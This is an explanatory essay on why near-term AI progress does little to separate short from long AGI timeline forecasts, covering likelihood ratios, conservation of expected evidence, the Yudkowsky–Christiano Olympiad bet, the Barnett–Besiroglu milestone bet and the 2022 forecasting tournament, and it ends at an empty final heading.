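# Why near-term AI progress barely separates short from long AGI timelines

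## When an observation can tell two AGI forecasts apart

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all the cognitive work people do. Some people who work on AI expect it within a few years, and others expect it in the 2040s or later. They still disagree after years of watching the same rapid progress. Another two or three years of results probably won't narrow the disagreement much, because people whose AGI forecasts are decades apart often make similar forecasts for the near term. A result that both sides expected gives neither side much reason to change its forecast.

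The reasoning uses only a little probability theory, but it is easy to get wrong. It starts with what an AGI forecast consists of.

### Timelines and the two camps

A timeline is a probability distribution over the year in which AGI arrives, with some chance for 2027, some for 2028, and so on into the next century. The Expert Survey on Progress in AI, sent to AI researchers in 2016, 2022 and 2023, asked each respondent for only three pairs of a year and a probability. Analysts then fit a smooth curve to each person's answers and combine the curves. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) explains that this takes a fair amount of judgement. Most people quote only the median, the year by which they think AGI is as likely as not to have arrived.

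People in the short-timeline camp have a median date for AGI within about a decade, and those in the long-timeline camp have one several decades away. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, is at the very short end. In January 2025, he said that AI "smarter than almost all humans at almost all things" would most likely come in 2026 or 2027 (Ord 2026, *Broad Timelines*). Ord's example of a long timeline is the researcher Ege Erdil, whose median for the full automation of remote work was 2045. Before ChatGPT, two decades would have counted as short. A long timeline then meant no sign of AGI in the next 30 years, and many people who held that view now say 10 or 20.

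These forecasts don't all concern the same event. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, defines AGI in its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) as an AI that equals or beats the best human experts in almost every kind of cognitive work. Erdil's 2045 forecast was about remote work. A commenter on *The case for AGI by 2030* cites a survey in which the median expert gave AI a 50% chance of automating all human jobs by 2116. Automating all jobs is a much higher bar than either of the other two. Part of the gap between two median forecasts may therefore come from different definitions. Ord compares AGI to a cloud on a mountainside, which is obvious from the valley but hard to locate once the mist begins, and adds that a February 2026 piece in *Nature* already counted frontier AI as AGI.

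Even with the definition fixed, a median is a poor summary of a forecast. Daniel Kokotajlo, co-author of *AI 2027* and a leading proponent of short timelines, had a median of 2030 when Ord wrote. His most likely year was 2028, yet he gave only a 27% chance of AGI by then, and his 80% interval ran from 2027 to some point after 2050. The AI Futures Project complained in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* that the *Guardian*, the *Washington Post* and others had compared its old most likely year with a new median. When a forecast has a long right-hand tail, the median is later than the most likely year, so the comparison exaggerates any lengthening of the timeline.

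AGI forecasts with medians of 2030 and 2050 can overlap substantially. A forecaster in 2026 might have a curve roughly like Kokotajlo's, with a median wait of four years, a 10% chance of a wait under about eight months, and a 10% chance of a wait over 25 years. (A log-normal curve, in which the logarithm of the waiting time follows a bell curve, fits those numbers.) A second forecaster might have the same curve stretched to a median wait of 24 years. The first gives 50% to AGI by 2030, about 40% to the two decades after that, and about 10% to anything later than 2050. The second gives about 10%, 40% and 50%. The two curves share a little more than half their area. Learning only that AGI had come between 2031 and 2050 would not favor either forecast, because both gave that period about 40%.

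In 2023, Kokotajlo, Erdil and the researcher Ajeya Cotra gave forecast curves for when AI could replace 99% of fully remote jobs. Ord sees much the same shape in all three, stretched by different amounts, with a lot of overlap. Ord's own median for transformative AI is 2038, with an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years. Transformative AI here means AI that could take over the world if misaligned and is doubling the rate of scientific progress.

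### The likelihood ratio

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which an observation should shift someone between two views. It is easiest to use with odds. The odds of a view are its probability divided by the probability of the alternative, so a belief of 50% is odds of 1 and a belief of 80% is odds of 4. For two rival views, the rule in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) comes to this:

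odds after = odds before × (probability of the observation on the short view ÷ probability of the observation on the long view)

The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio. A ratio above 1 favours the short view, a ratio below 1 favours the long view, and a ratio of exactly 1 leaves the odds between them unchanged.

The encyclopedia's worked example uses American deaths in 2000. Of the people who died that year, 57% were 75 or older, compared with 5.6% of those who survived. Learning that a randomly chosen American was 75 or older therefore multiplies the odds that this person died by about ten. The probability only rises to 8%, because it started below 1%. Two people who agree on the ratio can still reach very different probabilities if they started with very different ones.

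The further the ratio lies from 1, the greater the observation's diagnosticity. Heuer (1999) explained this term from intelligence analysis in *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, using the example of a fever. A high temperature is good evidence that a patient is ill but poor evidence about which illness it is, because many illnesses cause one. Heuer warned analysts that most of the evidence for their favourite hypothesis usually fits the other hypotheses too. The National Research Council's *Intelligence Analysis for Tomorrow* (2011) gives the example of a government that recalls its diplomats, which may be planning an attack or hoping to prevent one. The council also objected that Heuer's method, which sets out evidence and hypotheses in a grid, ignores how plausible each hypothesis was at the start. The odds form of Bayes' rule includes this starting plausibility as the "odds before".

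As an AI example with invented numbers, suppose the short camp gives an 80% chance that AI systems will reach some score on a benchmark, a standard set of test problems, by the end of next year, and the long camp gives it 70%. If AI reaches the score, the likelihood ratio is 80/70, or 1.14, and someone who gave the short view a 50% chance rises to 53%. If AI misses it, the ratio is 20/30, or 0.67, and the same person drops to 40%.

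A miss changes this person's belief three times as much as a hit does, because both camps thought a hit likely. The reverse is true for a feat both camps doubt. If they had given it 20% and 10%, a hit would have a ratio of 2 and raise a 50% belief to 67%, while a miss would lower it only to 47%. Forecasters have seen AI systems beat so many benchmarks that the 80-and-70 case is probably more common. Real forecasters in a 2022 tournament gave similar near-term numbers, though the groups there differed on AI risk, not on timelines.

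The effect on a disagreement between two people is even smaller. Suppose one person gives the short view a probability of 80% and another gives it 20%. After a hit, they move to about 82% and 22%, and the gap between them narrows from 60 percentage points to 59.8. Even after a miss, it narrows only to 58.4.

All of this takes the 80% and the 70% as given, but in practice getting them is the hard part. Anyone can look up the frequencies in the mortality example, but there is no such record of how often AI passes a given test in worlds where AGI comes in 2050. A median date doesn't imply any particular benchmark forecast either. Of two people who both say 2050, one might give AI a 40% chance of passing a test and the other 90%, because the first expects slow progress throughout and the second expects quick gains for a while, then a long struggle with whatever remains. Forecasters therefore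 have to be asked for these probabilities directly, ideally before the result is known.

### A year without AGI

The arrival of AGI, or its absence, is an observation too. Suppose that on the short view AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in any given year, and on the long view a 2% chance. Those rates put the medians about six and a half years and 34 years away. A year goes by without AGI. The short view gave that 90% and the long view 98%, so the ratio is 0.92, and a 50% belief in the short view slips to 48%. With constant yearly chances the ratios simply multiply:

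| Years without AGI | Probability on the short view | Probability on the long view | Likelihood ratio | Belief in the short view, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 98% | 0.92 | 48% |
| 5 | 59% | 90% | 0.65 | 40% |
| 10 | 35% | 82% | 0.43 | 30% |
| 20 | 12% | 67% | 0.18 | 15% |

If AGI arrives in the first year, the ratio is 10/2, or 5, and belief in the short view rises from 50% to 83%. It would take about 19 quiet years to move the odds equally far in the other direction. The strongest single piece of evidence for the short view is AGI's arrival, by which time the forecast is no longer needed. Ord concludes that planners can't wait for the uncertainty to clear, because it is very unlikely to do so until the events are upon them.

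The date of arrival also matters. If AGI arrived in the twentieth year, after nineteen years without it, the likelihood ratio for the whole record would be 0.99. Someone who started at 50% would be back at about 50% and still wouldn't know which yearly rate was right.

Tom Davidson applied the same logic in a framework for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation. He started with several distributions over the inputs AGI might require, including years of effort, number of researchers and computing power. He then reweighted them to account for sustained effort not having produced AGI by the end of 2020. This reduced the weight on distributions that had made early success likely, as happens to the short view in the table.

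Assuming a constant yearly chance of AGI is a simplification, and it may make early evidence look scarcer than it is. AGI may come with warning signs. If people with short timelines expect certain signs a few years before AGI, and people with long timelines don't expect them so soon, then seeing those signs would be meaningful evidence for short timelines. But it is hard to find signs on which the two groups' expectations differ enough.

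### Conservation of expected evidence

There is a check on all these numbers. Yudkowsky (2007), in *Conservation of Expected Evidence*, gives the rule that the probability one expects to hold after seeing the evidence, averaged over the possible results, must equal the probability one holds now. With S for the short view and E for the observation:

P(S) = P(S given E) × P(E) + P(S given not-E) × P(not-E)

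In the benchmark example, someone evenly split between the camps gives the hit a 75% chance, the average of 80% and 70%. A hit would raise their confidence in the camp that said 80% from 50% to 53.3%, and a miss, which has a 25% chance, would lower it to 40%. Weighted by their probabilities, these two results average to the original 50%, so the likely small rise has to balance the unlikely larger fall.

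So no one can count every outcome in favour of their own view. Yudkowsky illustrates this with Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of condemned witches and in 1631 described how their accusers reasoned. The accusers took a wicked life as proof of guilt, and a virtuous life too, since witches pretend to be good. Timeline arguments can make the same mistake. Anyone who takes a strong year of AI results as support for short timelines has to take a weak year as support for long ones, even if they explain it as a temporary delay. Likewise, a sceptic who would have counted the absence of a new capability as evidence for long timelines can't dismiss its arrival.

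People's forecasts already include the progress they expect. Someone who is sure that next year's models will be much better, and plans to shorten their timeline when those models arrive, should either shorten it today or admit that the models won't be a reason to shorten it.

The rule fixes only the average, though, so a rational forecast can be more likely to fall than to rise. Many forecasters believe the two should be equally likely. Lewis (2023), in *Rational predictions often update predictably*, points to questions about whether an event will happen before a deadline, where the forecast falls a little with each uneventful week and occasionally jumps. The AGI example works the same way. A person at 50% on the short view gives a 94% chance to a quiet year, which would lower them to 48%, and a 6% chance to AGI arriving, which would raise them to 83%. They can be nearly certain that their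 belief in the short view will be lower in a year and still have no reason to lower it now.

Forecasters can't consistently expect their probabilities to move a long way in a known direction. *Predictable updating about AI risk* (Carlsmith, 2023) is about the probability of catastrophe from AI, but the same arithmetic applies to timelines. Nobody can consistently give more than a 50% chance to their own probability later doubling. A person who puts AGI by 2030 at 10%, and who thinks they will more likely than not be at 20% or above once the next models are out, ought to be above 10% already.

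### Fast, surprising, or informative

Arguments about AI progress tend to conflate three questions: whether progress is fast, whether a result was surprising, and whether that result favours one timeline over another. These questions can have different answers.

Fast progress alone does little to distinguish short timelines from long ones. The AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* put actual progress at roughly 70 to 90% of the pace in *AI 2027*, which is very fast by most people's standards. Its authors' timelines got only slightly shorter, because they had expected something close to that pace. An outsider choosing between the two camps needs to know how much less likely the long-timelines camp had thought that pace was than the short-timelines camp had. If the difference is small, the likelihood ratio is near 1, however fast progress is.

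Surprise is an unreliable guide to how well a result separates the two forecasts. If both camps gave a result a 5% chance, it will surprise them both, but its likelihood ratio is 1, so it favors neither. If the short camp gave it 6% and the long camp 2%, it is about as surprising, but the ratio is 3, enough to raise a 50% belief in short timelines to 75%. A result can also be informative without being very surprising. If the short camp gave it 95% and the long camp 50%, the ratio is 1.9.

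An observation that surprises both camps suggests that neither had a good model of what was going on. Both may revise their forecasts in response, but the observation doesn't show which camp is right. Something like this seems to have happened already. By Ord's account, the average forecast on the forecasting site Metaculus for the time left until AGI fell from about 50 years to about 5 within a five-year window, and people with long timelines shortened theirs too. The two camps continued to disagree.

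Whether a result favours one timeline depends on what each side would have predicted, and people can dispute that while agreeing on every fact about the AI. Abram Demski and Tsvi Benson-Tilsen did so in *Do confident short timelines make sense?* (2025). Demski gave about a 50% chance of a general intelligence capable of rapid, open-ended self-improvement by 2029. One of Demski's early arguments was that models had progressed from writing at about elementary-school level (GPT-1, 2018) to undergraduate level (GPT-4, 2023) and graduate level (Claude 3 Opus, 2024), and that it would be an odd coincidence if progress stopped right around human ability. Benson-Tilsen replied that these models learn mostly from what humans have written, so if the method is missing something, we should expect progress to stall near human level. Demski accepted that this defeated the argument as stated and moved on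 to others, chiefly that AI companies had twice found new training methods when the old ones were no longer enough.

In Bayesian terms, Benson-Tilsen had shown that the staircase was also highly probable under the long view. The two views differ more about what happens above the top step, so a success there would have a likelihood ratio further from 1. The mathematics AI produced in 2026 is the obvious candidate, but the size of the update still depends on how likely people with long timelines would have thought it in advance.

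## Two attempts to bet on near-term milestones, 2021 and 2022

Calculating a likelihood ratio requires two probabilities that people rarely volunteer, and betting is one way to get them. In 2021, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, two researchers who had long worried about losing control of advanced AI, looked for a near-term question they could bet on. In 2022, researchers Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu offered a bet to anyone with short timelines. Both attempts ended with a clear loser but came nowhere close to settling the larger disagreement.

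### Two views that fit the same present

Yudkowsky and Christiano disagreed about takeoff speed, meaning how abruptly AI goes from being useful to transforming the world, which is a separate question from when AGI will arrive. Christiano expected a gradual takeoff, in which the world economy would double over some four-year period before anything could double it in one year. Yudkowsky thought AGI could come from a few new ideas, with little economic warning. Christiano had argued that a gradual takeoff means AI affects the world more and sooner, since so much happens before superintelligence. Yudkowsky (2021) called that framing disingenuous, because people who expect a slow takeoff usually expect the big effects to come further in the future.

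Christiano and Yudkowsky spent part of September 2021 looking for a bet, with Ajeya Cotra helping. In the transcript the three published that December, Cotra reminded Yudkowsky that Christiano had offered to bet on any quantity he liked. Yudkowsky replied that a bet still required an actual disagreement. Each man thought his own view fitted the present world very well, so both would forecast the next year by extending the same graphs. Yudkowsky imagined citing the shrinking time AI takes to go from human level to superhuman at a task, and Christiano replying that he would extrapolate that trend too.

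Cotra explained the problem by analogy with the Wright brothers' first aeroplane. Yudkowsky thought AI's equivalent of that first flight was still to come. Christiano thought it had already happened, perhaps with AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network, and that years of investment and improvement would be enough to get from there to AGI. The evidence available in 2021 was consistent with both views.

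Cotra proposed taking a basket of benchmarks and betting on how many would break upward from their trends within two or three years. Yudkowsky was wary of this as well. He expected most measurable trends to continue, partly because researchers optimise for whatever is measured. He thought people's sense of how intelligent a system seems would be harder to fool, but it is also much harder to score. The events he would have counted as big wins for Christiano, such as a $10 trillion training run or ordinary good programmers earning $20 million a year, were a long way off. Christiano's view didn't require either of them soon, so Yudkowsky couldn't win anything if they didn't happen.

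Yudkowsky also suggested an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers. He thought AI might prove it well before having much effect on the economy, and he hoped Christiano would find that surprising. Christiano gave a one-in-three chance that AI would prove it before the world economy was growing at a sustained 7% a year, which was higher than Yudkowsky had hoped. Yudkowsky put the chance of a proof at any time before the end of the world at 65% if the end was fairly far off, and 40% if it was within five years. The next day Christiano said such a proof wouldn't be that surprising. Since neither man thought it very unlikely, it would have been a poor test of their disagreement.

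They came closest to a real disagreement over new techniques. Christiano said he would be surprised if one clever idea helped more than four times the computing power in a field where many people were already working. He then looked up the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Its gain was roughly a hundredfold on English–German translation and tenfold on English–French. Christiano counted this against his view but kept the prediction for the future, while Yudkowsky expected more gains of that size. To bet on it, they would have had to agree on which fields were crowded enough, and companies would have had to publish how much computing their most expensive models took to match older results. Yudkowsky doubted that anyone would publish this.

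### Sixteen per cent against eight

In November 2021, Christiano and Yudkowsky settled on a question about the International Mathematical Olympiad, an annual contest for top high-school mathematicians. Contestants get six problems over two sessions of four and a half hours, and a gold medal usually takes about five correct solutions. Christiano (2022), in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, gave an 8% chance that an AI built before one of the Olympiads from 2022 to 2025 could win gold. Yudkowsky had said "at least 16%", which Christiano later treated as exactly 16%.

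The likelihood ratio in Yudkowsky's favour would be 16/8, or 2, if AI won gold, and 84/92, or 0.91, if it didn't. Someone who started at 50% for each man would move to 67% for Yudkowsky after a gold and to 48% without one. In the units Christiano used, Yudkowsky stood to gain one bit of credit and Christiano about an eighth of a bit. They had also looked for something Yudkowsky thought very unlikely, so that he could take the bigger risk, but found no clear disagreement that would be settled in time.

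Christiano also wrote down in advance how a gold would change his forecasts. It would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to about 40%, roughly doubling the odds, and his probability of a hard (very abrupt) takeoff from 30% to about 50%, multiplying the odds by about 2.3. He gave a gold a one-in-twelve chance, yet even after one he would have thought transformative AI by 2040 more likely not to happen. By conservation of expected evidence, the absence of a gold should have lowered the 25% to a little under 24%.

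Christiano was equally explicit about the bet's limits. It tested an intuition about theorem-proving, a field he had never worked in. Few people had invested much in the field, so there was hardly a trend to extrapolate. A jump there wouldn't show that jumps happen in crowded fields. A silver or bronze would change nothing. When a commenter objected that nobody should double their trust in Yudkowsky over a question neither man had studied for long, Christiano mostly agreed and moved the suggestion to a footnote.

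### July 2025

OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reached gold at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. Each company's system solved the first five problems and failed on the sixth, scoring 35 points out of 42, the gold threshold. According to *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025), traders on prediction markets and forecasters in a 2022 tournament had both thought a gold that year unlikely. The Olympiad's president confirmed Google's score. OpenAI hadn't entered through the organisers, and had three former medallists grade its proofs instead. The year before, Google DeepMind had reached silver, but only after people translated the problems into formal language, and its systems had needed up to three days on some. The 2025 system worked from the ordinary text within the time limit, which the software developer Simon Willison (2025) thought much more impressive.

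Yudkowsky had originally spoken of the capability existing "by end of 2025", while Christiano's version of the bet required a system built before the Olympiad it was tested on. Christiano told traders on Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, a prediction market about the bet, that he would judge by the stricter version. The July results met both versions. The market resolved yes in December, and a commenter under Christiano's original post reported that he had confirmed the outcome.

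Yudkowsky won, but neither man seems to have given new probabilities since, so the best guide to what Christiano should conclude is what he wrote in 2022. He said then that he would update somewhat less if AI won gold in only some of the years and couldn't solve the hardest problems, which is what happened. He had given AI a 4% chance of solving the hardest problem, as identified by a rule that selected problem six in 2025. The gold should therefore have raised his probability of transformative AI by 2040, but by less than the 15 points he had planned for.

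The 2025 Olympiad paper was also a weak test. The coach of the US team, Evan Chen, rates the difficulty of every Olympiad problem, and Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) used these ratings to compare the results with what AI could already do. The five solved problems were rated between 5 and 25, and the sixth was rated 50. Only one other Olympiad since 2000 had as many problems rated 25 or below. In 2024 a Google system had solved a problem rated 40, and in May 2025 another had solved one rated 30. Epoch AI concluded that the advance was mainly in reliability, since both systems wrote five complete proofs with a single submission each. An easy paper makes gold more likely whichever man is right, so it probably lowers the ratio to below 2. Christiano had foreseen some of this, and his 8% already allowed for a lucky year.

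The mathematician Daniel Litt, whom Willison quoted that week, thought the gold-medal result immensely impressive but said it obviously didn't mean an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis was clearly near. He noted that contestants spend about an hour and a half on each Olympiad problem, while good research takes months or years. He said some or all of the obstacles to AI doing such research might soon be overcome, but advised caution. By the time the bet was over, one commenter on Christiano's post could no longer remember which models of the world had led to the disagreement.

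### Seven milestones

Barnett and Besiroglu bet directly on timelines. In April 2022, someone posted a claim that there was a better than 30% chance of dangerously capable AI within three to seven years. Barnett and Besiroglu replied with *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*. They listed seven milestones and offered to bet that no more than one would happen by a deadline, at even odds for a deadline of 1 January 2026 or 3 to 1 in their own favour for 1 January 2030. Tomás B. took the first version at $500 a side, and Nathan Helm-Burger took the second, staking $1,500 against their $500.

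Barnett later went back over the list and was shocked at how poor most of the choices had been.

| Milestone | Barnett's later comment |
|---|---|
| Over 80% on every subject in MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge | Guessing alone scores 25%, and the trend pointed to over 90% within a few years |
| One training run using more than 10^30 calculations, or $1 billion of hardware at cloud prices | The existing growth trend would get there in about three and a half years |
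| Over 90% on MATH, a set of competition problems, without a calculator | About 80% of the problems need only routine methods |
| Over 80% on the hardest coding problems in APPS, at the first attempt | Wrong programs could pass the benchmark's checks |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad, on Christiano's criteria | Christiano may have exaggerated the difficulty |
| A robot that reliably does the dishes at close to human speed | Probably still a good choice |
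| Tesla's self-driving software making under one major mistake per 100,000 miles | The technology was already quite good, and many people drive further than that in a lifetime |

A more basic problem than the choice of tests was that a person who gave short timelines a 30% chance could easily refuse both versions of the bet. The first made sense only for someone who thought two milestones were more likely than not by 2026, and the second only for someone who put the chance at 75% or more by 2030. One reader said he roughly agreed with the original claim but still wouldn't take the bet. Barnett thought from the start that he would probably lose the 2030 version, and accepted it because the odds were good. So people on both sides expected several of the milestones to be met by 2030.

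They also disagreed about what the milestones meant. Barnett said he would be baffled if AGI were imminent while robots still couldn't do the dishes. Readers replied that an AI could be superb at software and very dangerous without being able to do them, so they would have seen no reason to lengthen their timelines if the robot had never appeared. Barnett saw a huge gap between doing well on benchmarks and reshaping the economy, so he wouldn't shorten his timelines by much if AI reached the benchmark milestones.

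MATH was the first milestone to put Barnett's bet in doubt. In mid-2022 Google's Minerva model scored over 50%, up from a previous best of 6.9%. Barnett lowered his estimated chance of winning to about 50% for 2026 and 25% for 2030. He also downloaded the problems, apparently for the first time, and found many of them simple. He said his median AGI date had moved only a few years closer, because he had mostly learned that the test was easy. Tomás B. replied that Barnett should still update, since existing models had evidently been able to do more than Barnett thought, and offered a second bet with a better test in place of MATH. Barnett declined, saying he knew of no other good dataset and didn't want to be careless again.

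GPT-4 came out in March 2023 with a high average on MMLU, and people began telling Barnett that he had lost. He pointed out that the bet required 80% on every subject, which a high average didn't prove. Two days later he conceded anyway, nearly three years early, having said he didn't look forward to years of people declaring victory. Besiroglu conceded that December. They would have lost in any case, because AI had passed the benchmark and mathematics milestones by late 2025, though not the ones involving dishes and driving.

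### Losing the bet and keeping the timeline

Barnett's own timeline became much shorter, though only partly because of the bet. In *Updating my AI timelines*, from December 2022, he gave a median of 2047 for transformative AI, down from around 2070, with 2035 as the most likely year. He dated transformative AI to the first year in which the world economy grows by more than 30%, or in which something of similar importance happens. He had come to think that language models could learn to reason over many steps, and that companies might spend far more on training than he had assumed. He had also built a forecasting model whose median was 2037, and had cut the delay he expected from regulation from 20 years to between 3 and 10. He also said he had learned from ChatGPT what existing models could do.

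After the concession, a reader told Barnett that he should now accept that AGI would arrive between 2025 and 2029. Barnett answered that it depended on the definition. His median for AI that scores very highly on college exams had moved from about 2030 to 2025. His median for AI that radically transforms human life had moved from about 2070 to 2047, and he still expected regulation, war or other setbacks to cause delays. He was speaking only for himself, and Besiroglu's timeline may have moved differently.

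It was reasonable for him not to go further, because the more likely a bettor thought a loss was, the less that loss can count against their view. Someone who takes an even bet needs only to think their chance of winning is a little better than 50%. Suppose that on their long view Barnett and Besiroglu gave themselves a 60% chance of winning, and so gave a 40% chance to two or more milestones being met. Even if the short view had made those milestones certain, the likelihood ratio would be 1/0.4, or 2.5, and a person who gave the short view 10% would rise to 22%. If they had given the milestones only a 5% chance, the ratio could have been as high as 20, and the same person could have risen to 69%.

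A bet on milestones is therefore useful only if the two sides give the outcome clearly different probabilities, agree beforehand that the result bears on the larger question, and can settle the bet while the answer still matters. The last condition is awkward for anyone who expects the world to change beyond recognition soon. Several readers told Barnett that money would be worth little to them if they won. The economist Bryan Caplan and Yudkowsky avoided this problem in their bet on the end of the world by having Caplan pay at the start. Yudkowsky pays him back if the world is still here in 2030. The Olympiad bet resolved soon enough, but the probabilities were only 8 points apart, and Christiano thought the result had little bearing on most of what he and Yudkowsky disagreed about. Barnett and Besiroglu's bet had a clear deadline, but its two sides never agreed on what the milestones would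 show.

Learning that a test was easier than it looked is a fair reason to update less when AI passes it, and Barnett was probably right that this had happened. But he and Besiroglu would presumably have counted missed milestones as support for their view, so reaching those milestones has to count against it, at least a little. The excuse becomes evasion when someone uses it for every benchmark AI passes and never names one that would count, because then only AGI itself could change their mind.

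Barnett could partly answer this charge. He had written about the gap between benchmarks and the economy within days of offering the bet, before any of the milestones looked close, and he paid up and moved his median by more than twenty years. His refusal to name a replacement for MATH was the weakest part of his defence. Christiano had a better defence because he had put numbers on his update more than three years before the result. Michael Vassar, who took the other side of a separate $500 bet described in *I bet $500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026*, asked his opponent how winning such a bet could get people to actually update. The best available answer is probably for both sides to write down beforehand what they would believe after each outcome.

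## The 2022 tournament: long-run disagreement, similar short-run forecasts

Each of those bets needed a willing opponent and a question both sides would accept. A forecasting tournament needs neither, because the organisers put the same questions to many people and record their probabilities before anyone knows the answers. The Forecasting Research Institute, a group that studies how to improve forecasts, ran one called the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. It had 169 participants and ended a month before ChatGPT came out.

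The tournament was about threats to human survival. When its organisers looked for the source of the disagreement over AI, they sorted people by how dangerous they thought AI was rather than by when they expected AGI. The results therefore bear on timelines only indirectly, but they are still useful because the same people made both long-run and near-term forecasts, and some of the near-term questions now have answers.

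### Stages and incentives

Of the 169 participants, 80 were superforecasters, generalists with a proven record of accurate forecasts, mostly on questions that resolve within two years. The other 89 were experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biological risks or climate change. Ezra Karger, an economist who helped run the tournament, called the experts a convenience sample in an interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). Some had ties to effective altruism, a movement that has long worried about AI. Three superforecasters told Karger they wouldn't take part because they thought the experts were wrong about the risks. So the participants may not be typical of either group.

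The tournament had four stages. Participants first made forecasts alone. They then joined teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, and revised their forecasts. Next, the organisers merged the teams so that superforecasters and experts had to argue with each other. Finally, each team saw the other teams' forecasts and could revise again. Participants explained their reasoning at every stage, writing more than five million words in total. They typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament, according to Matt Clancy's *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), which used the results to estimate future biological dangers.

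The tournament had 59 questions. Everyone had to give the chances of catastrophe and extinction from various causes by 2030, 2050 and 2100. Each person also received a random selection of 45 shorter-run questions and could answer more of them, and a few people answered them all. One of these, quoted in *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs*, was how much would be spent on computing for the largest AI experiment by the end of 2024, 2030 and 2050. As those dates suggest, "shorter-run" covered anything from two years to several decades.

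For questions with early answers, the institute set money aside to pay bonuses for accuracy in 2024 and 2030. It used a proper scoring rule, under which people maximise their expected payment by stating the probability they really believe. This wouldn't work for questions about 2100, because participants would have to wait decades to be paid. On the long-run questions, participants instead gave their own probability with no reward for accuracy, then earned money for correctly predicting what the superforecasters and the experts would say. The institute also offered cash prizes for the explanations that teammates found most useful.

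Karger and his colleagues had tested rewarding people for matching a panel's forecasts on 1,500 members of the public, using questions with known resolution dates. People paid to predict superforecasters' answers did about as well as people paid to predict the truth, and both groups did better than people who got no reward for accuracy. No one knows whether this also works for events 80 years away. In any case, the institute's main results for 2100 use the answers that carried no reward for accuracy.

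### AI extinction by 2100

At the end of the tournament, AI experts put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, about eight times the superforecasters' 0.38%. For an AI catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity, experts gave 12%, six times the superforecasters' 2%. Both groups gave about 0.004% for extinction from natural causes such as asteroids, where forecasters have a long record to go on, so the experts weren't more alarmed about everything.

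Months of argument made little difference. In their first private forecasts, the AI experts had given 6% and the superforecasters 0.5%. The gap shrank from 5.5 percentage points to 2.6, almost entirely because the experts lowered their forecasts, but their figure was still many times the superforecasters'. Karger et al. (2023), in *Forecasting existential risks*, the institute's report on the tournament, called the convergence minimal. Persuasion may explain little of it. Karger thought news about AI safety might have reassured some experts, and many more experts than superforecasters dropped out.

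The debates varied widely in quality. In one that Karger recalled, an expert cited the probabilities in a book by the philosopher Toby Ord, a superforecaster asked why anyone should trust one philosopher's opinion, and they made no progress. Other participants pointed out facts that their opponents had missed, and the opponents changed their forecasts.

Three issues came up repeatedly. People who were more worried about AI expected faster progress, doubted that developers could align AI systems (make them pursue the goals people intend), and thought companies and governments would deploy dangerous systems anyway. Those who were less worried expected progress to slow down and had more faith in alignment research and regulation. Only the disagreement about progress has much to do with when AGI will arrive, so two people could agree completely about the timing and still disagree widely about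 the risk.

Some of the questions were about AI's abilities and economic effects. These are the experts' and superforecasters' answers that Karger gave in the interview:

| Question | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest AI experiment by 2024 | about $65 million | $35 million |
| Year by which AI will have written three *New York Times* bestsellers | 2038 | 2050 |
| Year of the first advanced AI system, defined by a list of abilities | 2046 | 2060 |
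| Chance that world output grows by more than 15% in some year before 2100 | 25% | 2–3% |

Karger thought the agreement about AI's abilities was remarkable, since both groups expected machines to do things within a few decades that only people could do in 2022. He thought they disagreed most strongly about economic growth, apart from the questions about risk. But *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* notes that experts and superforecasters disagreed on most questions, and on AI most of all. A 12-year gap in the forecasts about bestsellers can look large or small, depending on how much disagreement one expected.

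### The most and least concerned thirds

Experts and superforecasters differ in many ways besides their views on AI risk, so the organisers grouped participants by how much risk they saw from AI. To see whether near-term expectations explained people's fears, they compared the median forecasts of the top and bottom thirds on the 45 shorter-run questions. Karger reported some differences but "surprising similarity". The medians were far apart on very few of these questions.

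Tournament participants who disagreed sharply about what AI would eventually do to the world expected much the same over the next few years. Karger said it would be "completely wishful thinking" to expect to know who was right after two years.

The agreement is less impressive than it seems from the total of 45 questions. They covered every subject in the tournament, including the price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity and the amount of carbon dioxide that machines would remove from the air. People who fear AI have no obvious reason to hold unusual views about hydrogen. Only the AI questions could have revealed a difference in expectations about AI, and there were far fewer of those. Each participant also answered only some of the 45, so the medians for a third of the participants could rest on quite few people's forecasts, and moderate differences would have been hard to spot.

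Medians can also hide a disagreement about unlikely outcomes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that both groups expect the best AI system to score 50 on some test. Both forecasts are bell curves, with a standard deviation of 10 points for the unworried group and 20 for the worried group. The medians are identical, but the worried group gives a score of 75 or more an 11% chance, while the unworried group gives it 0.6%. If AI then scores 75 or more, the likelihood ratio is 17, enough to raise a 50% belief in the worried group's view to 94%. In the real tournament, AI did much better on several tests than most participants had thought likely. To know how far those results should shift someone from one view to the other, we would need each group's probability for what happened.

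The finding is also hard to apply to timelines, because concern about AI depends on many things other than the speed of progress, as the debates showed. Participants who gave high probabilities to AI catastrophe also tended to give high ones to nuclear war and pandemics, which Karger thought might reflect a general belief about how fragile the world is. A person who thinks civilisation is fragile has no particular reason to expect a higher benchmark score next year, so the two groups might have agreed about near-term AI because they never disagreed much about AI's abilities.

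People with short and long timelines, by contrast, disagree about AI's abilities by definition, so their near-term forecasts should differ at least somewhat more than those of the tournament's two groups. The tournament results are still a reason not to assume that a large disagreement about the distant future must show up in forecasts for the next two years. To find out how much disagreement about AGI affects near-term forecasts, someone would have to sort forecasters by the date they expect AGI and compare their probabilities for the same AI milestones.

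### Does distance make forecasts extreme?

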